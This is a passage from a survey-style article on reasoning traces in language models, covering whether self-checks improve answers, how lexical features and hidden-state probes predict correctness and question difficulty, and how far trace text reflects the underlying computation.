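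More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a correct answer stayed correct or the model repeated the same wrong one. Usually, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of a model's tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which had the largest gain. AMC is an American competition that is easier than AIME, and OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

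| Test | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Share after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 | 2,345 | 48% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 6,597 | 3,472 | 34% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7,492 | 3,326 | 31% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 10,723 | 3,676 | 26% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 12,254 | 3,705 | 23% |

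The 90% figure may understate how much checking helps, because most first answers are already correct and leave nothing to fix. A better measure is the proportion of wrong first answers that end up right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell by two thirds, from 7.8% to 2.6%. On AIME 2024, it fell only from 18.3% to 17.9%.

The large effect on MATH-500 could still be an artefact of answer extraction. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for a first answer, the run will look as if the model made an error and then fixed it. Human reviewers judged about 6% of 426 extracted answers to be wrong extractions, an error rate about as large as the whole gain of 5.2 points.

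Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reached a similar result in a pilot experiment. They ran Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and had GPT-4.1 label the traces. Over 90% of revisions left the answer's correctness unchanged. This category is broader than Kang and colleagues' "confirmatory" because it includes replacing one wrong answer with another. The result has the same weakness, since models solve most MATH-500 problems and there are few errors to correct.

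Han and colleagues report that verification and revision dominate the traces, while Li and colleagues report that verification makes up about a tenth of the tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Han and colleagues counted how often each operation occurred, regardless of its length, and combined verification with revision.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked more closely at what such checks contain. They divided reasoning into 17 categories and labelled 277,534 steps, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They distinguished several kinds of reflection: noticing a possible error, working out its cause, imagining what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy as a result. Most reflection in the traces was of the first kind. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers after giving them, all for formatting. QwQ corrected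 none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Reflection appeared in 23.3% of the steps in correct traces and 22.1% in incorrect ones, which was not a significant difference. In a newer model, MiniMax-M2, correct traces contained a larger share of self-monitoring than incorrect ones. Whether checking signals success may therefore depend on how well a particular model checks.

### Checks before the first answer

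The results above mostly concern checks on a complete answer, but a model can also catch a mistake partway through a calculation. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of check in *ReasoningFlow*. They turned 1,260 responses from five models into graphs whose arrows record relations such as "verifies", "contradicts" and "follows from". The reasoning models made an average of 19.1 checks per trace during the solution and 6.1 on the final answer.

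Lee and colleagues then examined the places where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step. A language model judged the corrected steps valid more often than the originals, and correct final answers were much more likely to depend on the corrected steps. Kang and colleagues' method misses corrections made before the first answer, so their conclusion that reflection rarely corrects errors applies to reflection after that answer, not to all verification.

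Looking only at explicit corrections is also biased, because it leaves out every check that found nothing. It can show that corrections are usually improvements, but not how many checks it takes to get one. The graphs are also imperfect. On human-annotated traces, the best automatic labeller scored 0.65 out of 1 for finding and naming the arrows, on a measure that penalises both missed and false arrows.

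### Removing checks and asking for more

Interventions can test whether checks matter. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise a possible answer, and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as one appeared. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. The drop is close to the 3.5 points they had attributed to reflection in their observational analysis. Some of the loss may have come from the detector stopping runs at lines that were not answers.

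They then trained a second small model to predict, from the question alone, whether a run would need to correct itself. If it predicted a correction, Qwen3-8B could continue until its third answer. Accuracy recovered to 81.8%, with a saving of 24.5%.

Other researchers suppress the word "wait", which often introduces a check. Earlier experiments that blocked it completely had mixed results. Wang, Feng and colleagues, for instance, blocked the words QwQ-32B used most often in 32 runs on AIME 2025, so their list targeted common words rather than useless checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that checks that merely reaffirm what the model has already established tend to begin with a word the model gave a low probability. Its more selective method blocks "wait" only when the word's probability is below a threshold.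 With thresholds up to about 0.3, the traces became shorter and performance held up. This suggests that many checks are dispensable, but that they are not a random selection.

Asking a model to reflect more can also help. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and told the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with examples of how to do so. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

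The instructions may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers gave them only after answers they knew were wrong, and some runs would have succeeded on a second attempt by chance. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to give the instructions after right answers too, and the model might then change some of those to wrong ones. An experiment could measure the net benefit by giving the instructions after every first answer and comparing the results with plain continuations from the same points.

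A more direct way to test what "wait" signals is to plant an error. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic mistake. They recorded how often the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. From the rate after mistakes (hits) and the rate after correct steps (false alarms), they calculated two numbers:

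d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate to the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the word separates mistakes from correct steps better, and a lower c means that the model uses it more readily in both cases. For example, if training raises hits from 60% to 80% and false alarms from 40% to 55%, d′ rises from 0.51 to 0.72 and c falls from 0 to −0.48. Kou and colleagues found that d′ rose and c fell when one of the OLMo-3 models went through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A "wait" from such a model carries some information about errors, but the model also writes "wait" more often when nothing is wrong.

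### How training changes the pattern

Ren and colleagues tracked the link between these behaviours and correctness while training Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. At several points during training, they tested the model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on GPQA Diamond, and counted keywords for checking and switching. The table gives matches per 1,000 tokens for correct runs, then incorrect runs.

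| Test and training step | Accuracy | Verification (correct, incorrect) | Switching (correct, incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 20 | 14.8% | 10.8, 1.9 | 0.9, 3.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, 80 | 43.3% | 10.4, 5.9 | 6.8, 8.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, 640 | 55.1% | 6.7, 4.0 | 7.3, 8.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, 20 | 28.3% | 8.0, 2.9 | 5.8, 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 80 | 49.0% | 7.3, 4.2 | 8.8, 7.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, 320 | 60.9% | 6.4, 6.5 | 6.7, 8.7 |
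| GPQA Diamond, 640 | 63.3% | 6.1, 5.3 | 6.5, 8.0 |

At training step 20, correct runs on LiveCodeBench had nearly six times the verification rate of incorrect ones. By step 640 the ratio was 1.7. On GPQA Diamond the ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.1 over the same period, with no difference at step 320. Correct runs on GPQA Diamond also switched more than incorrect ones at steps 20 to 80, but less from step 160 onwards. A threshold chosen at one stage of training could therefore fail to separate correct from incorrect runs at another, or even select the incorrect ones.

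Part of the early gap probably comes from long, repetitive failures, which dilute the verification rate of incorrect runs. Between steps 10 and 20, the average LiveCodeBench response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 14,600, while accuracy fell by more than half. The group of correct runs also grows as the model improves, from 115 at step 20 to 275 at step 640, and presumably comes to include harder problems.

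The keyword lists make the switching results less reliable than the verification results. The list for programming includes "greedy" and "binary search", which a model may write while following a single plan. The list for GPQA Diamond includes "equilibrium" and "mechanism", which are ordinary chemistry words. "Rule out" and "dimensional analysis" count as both verification and switching. Ren and colleagues treat switching as auxiliary evidence.

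Models can also become more accurate without using words associated with checking. Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still almost never wrote the word, and similar openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. By contrast, fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word into 13 of 14 models. One model may therefore write "wait" more often than another because of its training data, not because it checks more. Using a language model to label revisions isn't a reliable alternative, since Kou and colleagues found that its labels can show the opposite trend to human labels.

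Training on traces that include checks can raise a model's accuracy for reasons other than better checking. Kang and colleagues took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, made versions cut after the first, second and so on up to the sixth statement of an answer, and trained two small models on each version. All versions had the same total number of tokens, so those with longer traces covered fewer problems. With Qwen3-8B's traces, cutting at the sixth answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points, averaged over the two small models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra text exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

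Training on more examples of successful correction didn't help either. When Kang and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at around 4% to 6%.

### Why correct runs can have more verification but less review

The conflicting findings use different definitions. Feng and colleagues' review ratio includes verification, but also restating, deleting and rewinding. These two invented runs, in which tokens stand in for characters, satisfy both findings:

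| | Correct run | Incorrect run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens |
| Verification | 960 tokens (12%) | 1,260 tokens (9%) |
| Restating and undoing | 1,200 tokens (15%) | 3,500 tokens (25%) |
| Review ratio | 27% | 34% |

The correct run has a higher verification share and a lower review ratio, although it contains fewer tokens of verification because it is shorter.

Some evidence suggests that verification and restatement behave differently. In Li and colleagues' regression, the share of verification had a positive coefficient, but returning to the problem statement had a negative one, both in the middle of a calculation (−0.33) and after a check (−0.25). However, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that correct traces more often recalled and reorganised intermediate results, a kind of restatement that may keep useful information from getting lost in a long trace. The review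 ratio combines verification with both kinds of restatement, and the mix could vary enough between models to explain why Claude 3.7 did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

The comparisons also treat difficulty differently. Feng and colleagues compared runs within each question, whereas Li and colleagues, Ren and colleagues and the HorizonMath team all pooled different problems. Pooling favours verification, which often takes up a larger share of the trace on easy problems. In Kang and colleagues' data, all eight models spent fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on AIME 2025, but those tokens made up a larger share of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 23% on AIME 2025 and 48% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues found a larger difference when they tested Qwen3-32B on the school word problems in GSM8K, where verification took 56% of its tokens instead of 11%. DeepSeek-R1's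 share fell slightly. When the share is higher on easy problems, correct runs will have a higher average verification share simply because more of them come from those problems.

For exploration, the bias is in the opposite direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that models proposed more hypotheses as problems became harder and traces longer. A comparison that pools easy and hard problems will therefore associate exploration with failure, even if exploration helps on every problem.

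Apart from difficulty, success can raise the verification share because a model needs an answer before it can check one. Suppose a model always spends 2,000 tokens checking its first answer, and these checks never change anything. If it finds the answer after 3,000 tokens, verification makes up 2,000/5,000, or 40%, of the trace. If it takes 12,000 tokens, the share is 14%. If it never finds an answer and submits an unchecked guess, the share is zero. The verification share would then predict success even though the checks don't contribute to it. The same can happen across runs on a single question, since the model finds the answer sooner in some runs than in others.

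Several findings fit this account. Verification increases towards the end of a trace, and checking straight after an answer has a positive coefficient in Li and colleagues' regression. Hwang and colleagues found that "wait" mostly introduces double-checking once the probability of the right answer has jumped. Exploration shows the reverse pattern, because a model keeps proposing ideas until it finds a solution. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 traces, new hypotheses came on average 35% of the way through correct traces and 47% through incorrect ones.

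Models check wrong answers too, so the verification share tracks whether a model has found an answer that seems checkable, which may not be correct. How often such answers are correct may depend on the problem. Many HorizonMath problems give a decimal value to match, so the model can reject a wrong formula in one line and has good reason to confirm a right one to more digits. Competition problems usually give no such value, and a model with a doubtful answer may go over the same work repeatedly. This could explain why Feng and colleagues found a higher review ratio in failed runs, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of problem in this way.

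Kang and colleagues' AIME runs would allow a better test, because each model attempted each problem 32 times. Researchers could compare correct and incorrect runs on the same problem, separate verification from restatement, and count how often each occurs before and after the first answer. If correct runs contained more verification only after the first answer, the extra verification would mostly result from having found an answer. If they also contained more beforehand, that would support Lee and colleagues' evidence that checks during the solution help produce the right answer.

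## How well trace features predict correctness and difficulty

An average difference in a feature is of little use to someone judging a single trace. They need to know how reliably the feature separates correct runs from incorrect ones, or hard questions from easy ones, and whether a rule fitted on one set of problems works on another.

### Ranking runs and ranking questions

AUROC measures how well a feature ranks cases. Suppose hedges appear in 5%, 8% and 12% of the sentences in three correct runs, and in 10% and 20% of the sentences in two wrong runs. The correct run has the lower hedging rate in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong run (the exception is 12% against 10%), so the hedging rate has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

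In most test sets, nearly every pair of a correct and an incorrect run compares runs on different questions. With 100 questions and 16 runs on each, half of them correct for every question, there are 800 × 800 = 640,000 pairs. Only 100 × 8 × 8 = 6,400 of these, or 1%, compare two runs on the same question. With one run per question, there are no same-question pairs. A feature that only tracks question difficulty can therefore get a high AUROC.

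The invented runs used to introduce Simpson's paradox are an extreme case. A rule that favours shorter runs has a pooled AUROC of 0.81 on them, but an AUROC of 0 on each question separately. The pooled score is high because 81 of the 100 correct-wrong pairs compare one of the nine correct runs on the easy question with one of the nine longer, wrong runs on the hard question.

Whether this is a problem depends on the use. Knowing which questions are hard helps in deciding which answers to send to a human expert. It doesn't help in choosing among several runs on one question, where the rule above would pick a wrong run every time.

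### Words that go with wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, looked for warning signs in the vocabulary of traces. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, where the models were right about 70% of the time, and on 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many subjects, where they were right about 9% of the time. For each word, they divided the accuracy of the traces that contained it by the model's overall accuracy. These are four of the strongest words, with 95% margins:

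| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, HLE | Claude 3.7, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.29 | 0.54 ± 0.24 |
| guess | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.23 |
| stuck | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |
| hard | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.25 | 0.85 ± 0.24 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, its accuracy was about 30% instead of 72.5%. No word predicted success as reliably as "guess" predicted failure.

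Some of this could come from length, since longer traces are more likely to contain any given word. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every additional 1,000 words, so even a neutral word would tend to look harmful. Topic may matter too. The 25 most harmful words include "positions", "combination" and "constraints", which suggest combinatorics, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of the discrete mathematics problems but 78% of the algebra problems. On HLE, length had no clear relation to accuracy, so it can't explain the results there, although the margins of error are wide.

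The share of sentences that hedge depends less on length. It correlated with accuracy at −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and at −0.10 and −0.04 on HLE. Correlations shrink when one outcome is rare, as correct answers are on HLE. If hedging rates were normally distributed, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.54, in the same order. By that estimate, the signal is weak on both benchmarks and differs less between them than the correlations suggest.

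Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict correctness from the 25 words and other features. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, each coded as 0 or 1.

| Predictor | Omni-MATH | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Omni-MATH | 0.354 | 0.263 |
| Network trained on HLE | 0.239 | 0.229 |
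| "Wrong" if any of the five strongest words appears | 0.305 | 0.215 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.065 | 0.085 |

The words predicted correctness much better than the models' own confidence ratings did, and networks trained on one benchmark kept much of their accuracy on the other. The transfer is less impressive because the researchers chose the 25 words for being harmful on both benchmarks, so the word list already reflected traces the networks had not trained on. A clean test would choose the words on one benchmark and apply them to the other.

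The practical value of such a predictor depends on how often the model is right. Half the answers in the test sets were correct, so a coefficient of 0.354 means the predictor was at most 68% accurate, and 0.229 means at most 61%. If its errors on these sets were evenly divided between right and wrong answers, keeping only the Omni-MATH answers it approved would raise the share that are correct from 70% to about 83%. Doing the same on HLE would raise it from 9% to about 14%.

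### Words in short justifications

Wording can also predict correctness when the model writes only a sentence or two. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for a reason, and briefly justify each label. The models wrote these justifications to accompany a label, so they are not reasoning traces. The researchers trained classifiers on 30,300 justifications to predict whether each label matched the human experts' label.

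The best classifier was a random forest (many decision trees that vote), with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. This means that 80.7% of the labels it classified as correct were correct, and it identified 85.4% of the correct labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. For comparison, classifying every label as correct would give an F1 of 0.70, since these figures and the overall accuracy of 81.1% imply that about 54% of the labels were correct. The classifier identified about 76% of the wrong labels.

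Justifications for correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", while justifications for wrong labels contained more hedges, such as "might" and "could". Contrasting words such as "but" showed no significant difference. But causal words are too rare to help judge whether a single label is correct. They occurred 0.18 times per 100 words for correct labels and 0.12 times for wrong ones. In justifications of 22 words, that is about one causal word in every 25 justifications for correct labels and one in every 38 for wrong labels.

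The classifier must therefore have relied mostly on other words, and many of these show which label the model chose. "Verbatim", for instance, is typical of justifications for the label "restating". If models get some labels right more often than others, a classifier can predict correctness fairly well just by recognising the label, as it can by recognising hard questions. Separate classifiers for each label had F1 scores of 0.78 for restating but only 0.48 for pressing for a reason, although F1 also depends on how often each label is correct. Ahtisham and colleagues also split the justifications into training and test sets at random. Several models labelled the same remarks, so justifications of the same remark probably ended up in both sets, which would inflate the scores.

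Errors by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were the easiest to detect, with F1 scores above 0.85, compared with 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A detector built for one model may therefore work less well on another whose incorrect justifications resemble its correct ones more closely.

### Predicting how hard a question is for people

Exam boards usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on hundreds of students, which is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues, who trained the small RoBERTa classifier to label sentences with ThinkARM's eight categories, developed Epi2Diff to predict difficulty from model traces instead.

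QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B write traces for each exam question under four prompts. One is a plain request for a solution, and the other three are instructions to answer as a weak, medium or strong student. The classifier assigns every sentence to one of 8 categories, and a program then computes 83 numbers per trace: 3 lengths, a token count and a share for each category, and 64 counts of transitions from one sentence's category to the next.

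The program averages these numbers over the traces and adds an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, then predicts the difficulty.

Wang and colleagues tested Epi2Diff on SAT questions (mathematics, and reading and writing), English comprehension questions from Cambridge exams, and questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE). The SAT questions are labelled easy, medium or hard. The other two sets have numerical difficulties, so the score for them is R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain.

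| Exam | Measure | Best other method | Epi2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | Accuracy | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| SAT Reading and Writing | Accuracy | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Cambridge | R² | 0.299 | 0.396 |
| USMLE | R² | 0.076 | 0.121 |

Epi2Diff came first on all four exams, but its margins on the SAT were small. It beat the best alternative by seven of 215 questions in mathematics and two of 268 in reading and writing. The paper emphasises an average relative gain of 8.1% on the SAT sets over large language models fine-tuned for the task. That average must include weak models, because the gain over the best of them was 4.6% in mathematics and 1.9% in reading and writing. Epi2Diff's clearest improvement was on the Cambridge questions. On the medical questions, all the methods left most of the variation unexplained.

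Wang and colleagues removed parts of the input on SAT Math to find out what the traces contributed. The last two rows show methods that use no traces.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trace lengths | 55.3% |
| Question embedding | 60.9% |
| All 83 trace features | 63.7% |
| Question embedding and trace lengths | 67.0% |
| Question embedding and all trace features except the 3 lengths | 70.2% |
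| Question embedding and all 83 trace features | 73.0% |
| Features a language model extracted from the question text | 68.3% |
| Best fine-tuned language model reading the question text | 69.8% |

Adding trace features to the question embedding raises the score by 12 percentage points, and adding length alone gives half of that gain. But the embedding makes poor use of the question text, since a fine-tuned model that reads only the question comes within about 3 points of the full method. So traces do seem to contain information about human difficulty, but a fine-tuned model can get much of it from the question alone. The 73.0% score may also be slightly optimistic, because it comes from the best of many designs compared on the same 215 questions. Most of the alternatives that combined the embedding with all the trace features scored between 68% and 71%.

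Total length had the largest effect of any feature in Wang and colleagues' fitted model. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the predicted difficulty by 0.24 on a scale from 0 (easy) to 2 (hard), compared with 0.09 for the number of transitions from analysis to calculation. Removing the three length features doesn't remove the information about length, because the eight token counts add up to roughly the length of the trace and the transition counts grow with it. When the researchers replaced the transition counts with proportions, which depend much less on length, accuracy fell to 68.8%. They conclude that harder questions produce a different structure of reasoning as well as longer traces. Structure may matter, but some of its apparent contribution probably comes from length.

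As predicted difficulty rose, the share of the trace spent on verification fell slightly and the share spent on calculation increased. This fits the earlier observation that verification takes up more of the trace on easy problems. A correctness predictor based on the verification share could therefore succeed across questions by identifying the easy ones.

Models are poor at judging how hard a question is when asked directly. Without examples, GPT-5 rated the difficulty of SAT Math questions with 34.9% accuracy, and its other scores are close to what it would get by giving nearly every question the same label. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that difficulty estimates from more than 20 models differed systematically from how hard the questions were for humans, and that larger models did not reliably do better.

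Traces are a better guide to how hard questions are for models. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) covers 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. With reasoning on, output length explained about 56% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy. The error rate of students who took the exam explained less. The researchers still measured difficulty by student error rate, because they couldn't use a measure based on the models' own behaviour to test whether models fail on the same questions as people.

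### Signals inside the model

A trace is only the model's visible output. For each token, every layer of the model also computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind is a logistic regression.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained such probes on five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on QwQ-32B. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the intermediate answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct, and gave the probe the model's hidden state at the end of the piece. Many of the best probes were the simplest kind, so the information is easy to extract.

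The AUROC for the distilled Llama-8B model was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on the school word problems in GSM8K and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. The AUROC for the distilled Qwen-32B model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test used only 25 problems.

These scores also mix differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. The MATH test for Llama-8B contained 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems, about seven per problem, and those seven are often the same answer repeated. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer around eight times per run, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. When all the answers in a trace are the same, they are all right or all wrong, so a probe can score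 well just by recognising which problems the model solves. Lugoloobi and colleagues could already predict which problems a model would solve fairly well before it had written anything.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe can predict if an answer will be correct before the model states it. On MATH traces, the probe read hidden states from the text leading up to each intermediate answer. It was right 65% of the time a tenth of the way through that text, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would score about as well as the probe did at the end. The researchers trained the probe to give extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower its accuracy but make it more useful. The rise in accuracy still suggests that information about whether the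 answer will be correct builds up before the model writes it.

The researchers used the probe to stop Llama-8B on MATH at the first answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens. But this comparison favors the probe, which can stop early on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones. A fairer comparison would set the number of answers for each question from a difficulty estimate made before the trace began. If the probe still did better, it would be detecting something about the answers themselves.

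In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured 1,036 concepts, rather than correctness, in Qwen3-8B's traces on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. They represented each concept as a direction, which they found by generating pairs of stories that contrast the concept with its opposite and subtracting the average hidden states of one group from those of the other. Correct and incorrect traces began with similar levels of uncertainty. Near the end, correct traces shifted sharply towards confidence, while incorrect ones stayed uncertain.

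This shift is the internal counterpart of hedging words, but it is again an average difference. The paper gives no score for predicting single runs and doesn't compare runs on the same question. Since the shift comes at the end, it may only mark where the model has reached its final answer.

Only one of these comparisons tests text and hidden states on the same prediction task, and its target is backtracking rather than correctness. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that surface features of the text predicted backtracking with an AUROC of up to 0.80, and that probes did better. At a 5% false positive rate, probes detected up to 47% of backtracks. Only 3% to 10% of steps were backtracks, so even at the 47% detection rate, about a quarter to a half of the flagged steps would be backtracks. Backtracks also tended to follow one another,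 which makes the next one easier to predict from the text alone.

According to *Backtracking is Decorative*, a model's change of direction is determined before it writes the word that marks it. The hidden state therefore contains information that the text doesn't yet show, which would explain why probes have an advantage here. But probes wouldn't necessarily beat text by the same margin at predicting correctness.

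### Transfer between kinds of problem

A predictor fitted on one kind of problem may fail on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this for their Llama-8B probes. Each cell below gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a probe assigns and the share of answers that are correct.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
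|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe's rankings of answers transfer to new datasets better than its probabilities do. A probe trained on logic questions ranked mathematics answers fairly well, even better than it ranked logic answers, but its calibration error rose from 0.07 to between 0.17 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.9 set on one dataset therefore can't be relied on to accept answers that are 90% correct on another. One cause is that the share of correct answers varies between datasets, from about 77% on MATH to 35% on AIME. That can't be the only cause, because the logic probe was also badly calibrated on AIME, where the share of correct answers was fairly close to the 44% on logic.

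None of these experiments applies a predictor trained on mathematics to programming. Ren and colleagues' keyword counts give some reason to think it might transfer poorly. Early in training, their model's correct runs contained more switching words than its incorrect runs on science questions, but fewer on programming problems. A rule learned on one subject would have favoured incorrect runs on the other, although the different keyword lists used for the two subjects may explain part of this difference.

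### Before and after the run ends

Some predictors are available while the model is still writing, and others only when it has finished.

| Predictor | Earliest use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | Before the trace | Access to hidden states |
| Probe on an intermediate answer | During the trace | Access to hidden states |
| Length so far | During the trace | A token count |
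| Warning words or backtracks so far | During the trace | Readable text |
| Total length, category shares, position relative to the end | After the trace | A finished trace, plus labels for the shares |
| Failed-step fraction | After the trace | A finished trace and a graph of it |

A signal available during the run can save computation, because a program could use it to stop the model once it has a good answer, abandon a run that looks unlikely to succeed, or pass the question to a stronger model. Signals that need the finished trace can't do this, but they can help choose among completed runs, as Feng and colleagues did with the failed-step fraction, or decide which answers a person should check. Epi2Diff also needs finished traces, but an exam board with weeks to assemble a test has time to wait for them.

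A feature computed on a finished trace can't be applied unchanged to an unfinished one. Exploration tends to come early, so an unfinished trace may look like a failing one. Suppose a model explores for 1,500 of its first 5,000 tokens, then solves the problem and finishes at 15,000 tokens with no more exploration. Its exploration share is 30% at the first point and 10% at the end. A rule that stopped runs above 20% would have cut off this successful run. The five-word rule can instead miss a failing run, because it predicts success until one of the words appears.

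Researchers therefore have to fit and test a stopping rule on partial traces, as *The Shape of Overthinking* did for backtracks. Its rule was clearly better than no filter only at 12,000 words, when most of the possible savings were already lost.

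## What the text of a trace shows about the computation behind it

A labeller marks a sentence as verification because it reads like a check. The model may have compared two results at that point, with its answer still open to change. Or its answer may have been fixed much earlier, and the model then wrote the words that usually come next in such texts. Both cases get the same label, so counts and shares computed from the labels can't be used to tell them apart.

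A phrase in a trace can predict correctness even if the step it describes has no effect on the answer, because a state inside the model can affect both the wording and the answer. Suppose that in half of its runs, a model settles on an answer early, before the trace states it. Those runs are correct 90% of the time, and 80% of them contain "let me verify". The other runs are correct 40% of the time, and 30% of them contain the phrase. Runs with the phrase are then correct 76% of the time and runs without it 51%, even if checking never changes an answer.

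### Right answers with invalid traces

To compare the statements in a trace with what a problem requires, researchers need problems whose every step a program can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of artificial school word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a marsh contains. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

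A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the right inputs, makes no arithmetic mistake and ends with the quantity in the question. The program would reject a trace that added the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to 18, even though the trace would still reach 14 because both numbers are 21.

The team trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on 4,096 problems at each level, including levels beyond the training range. The models differed only in the traces they learned from. One learned from valid traces with no unnecessary steps, and another from swapped traces, each taken from an unrelated problem. Others learned from traces whose opening sentences had all their tokens shuffled, and one learned to answer without a trace.

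| Traces in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
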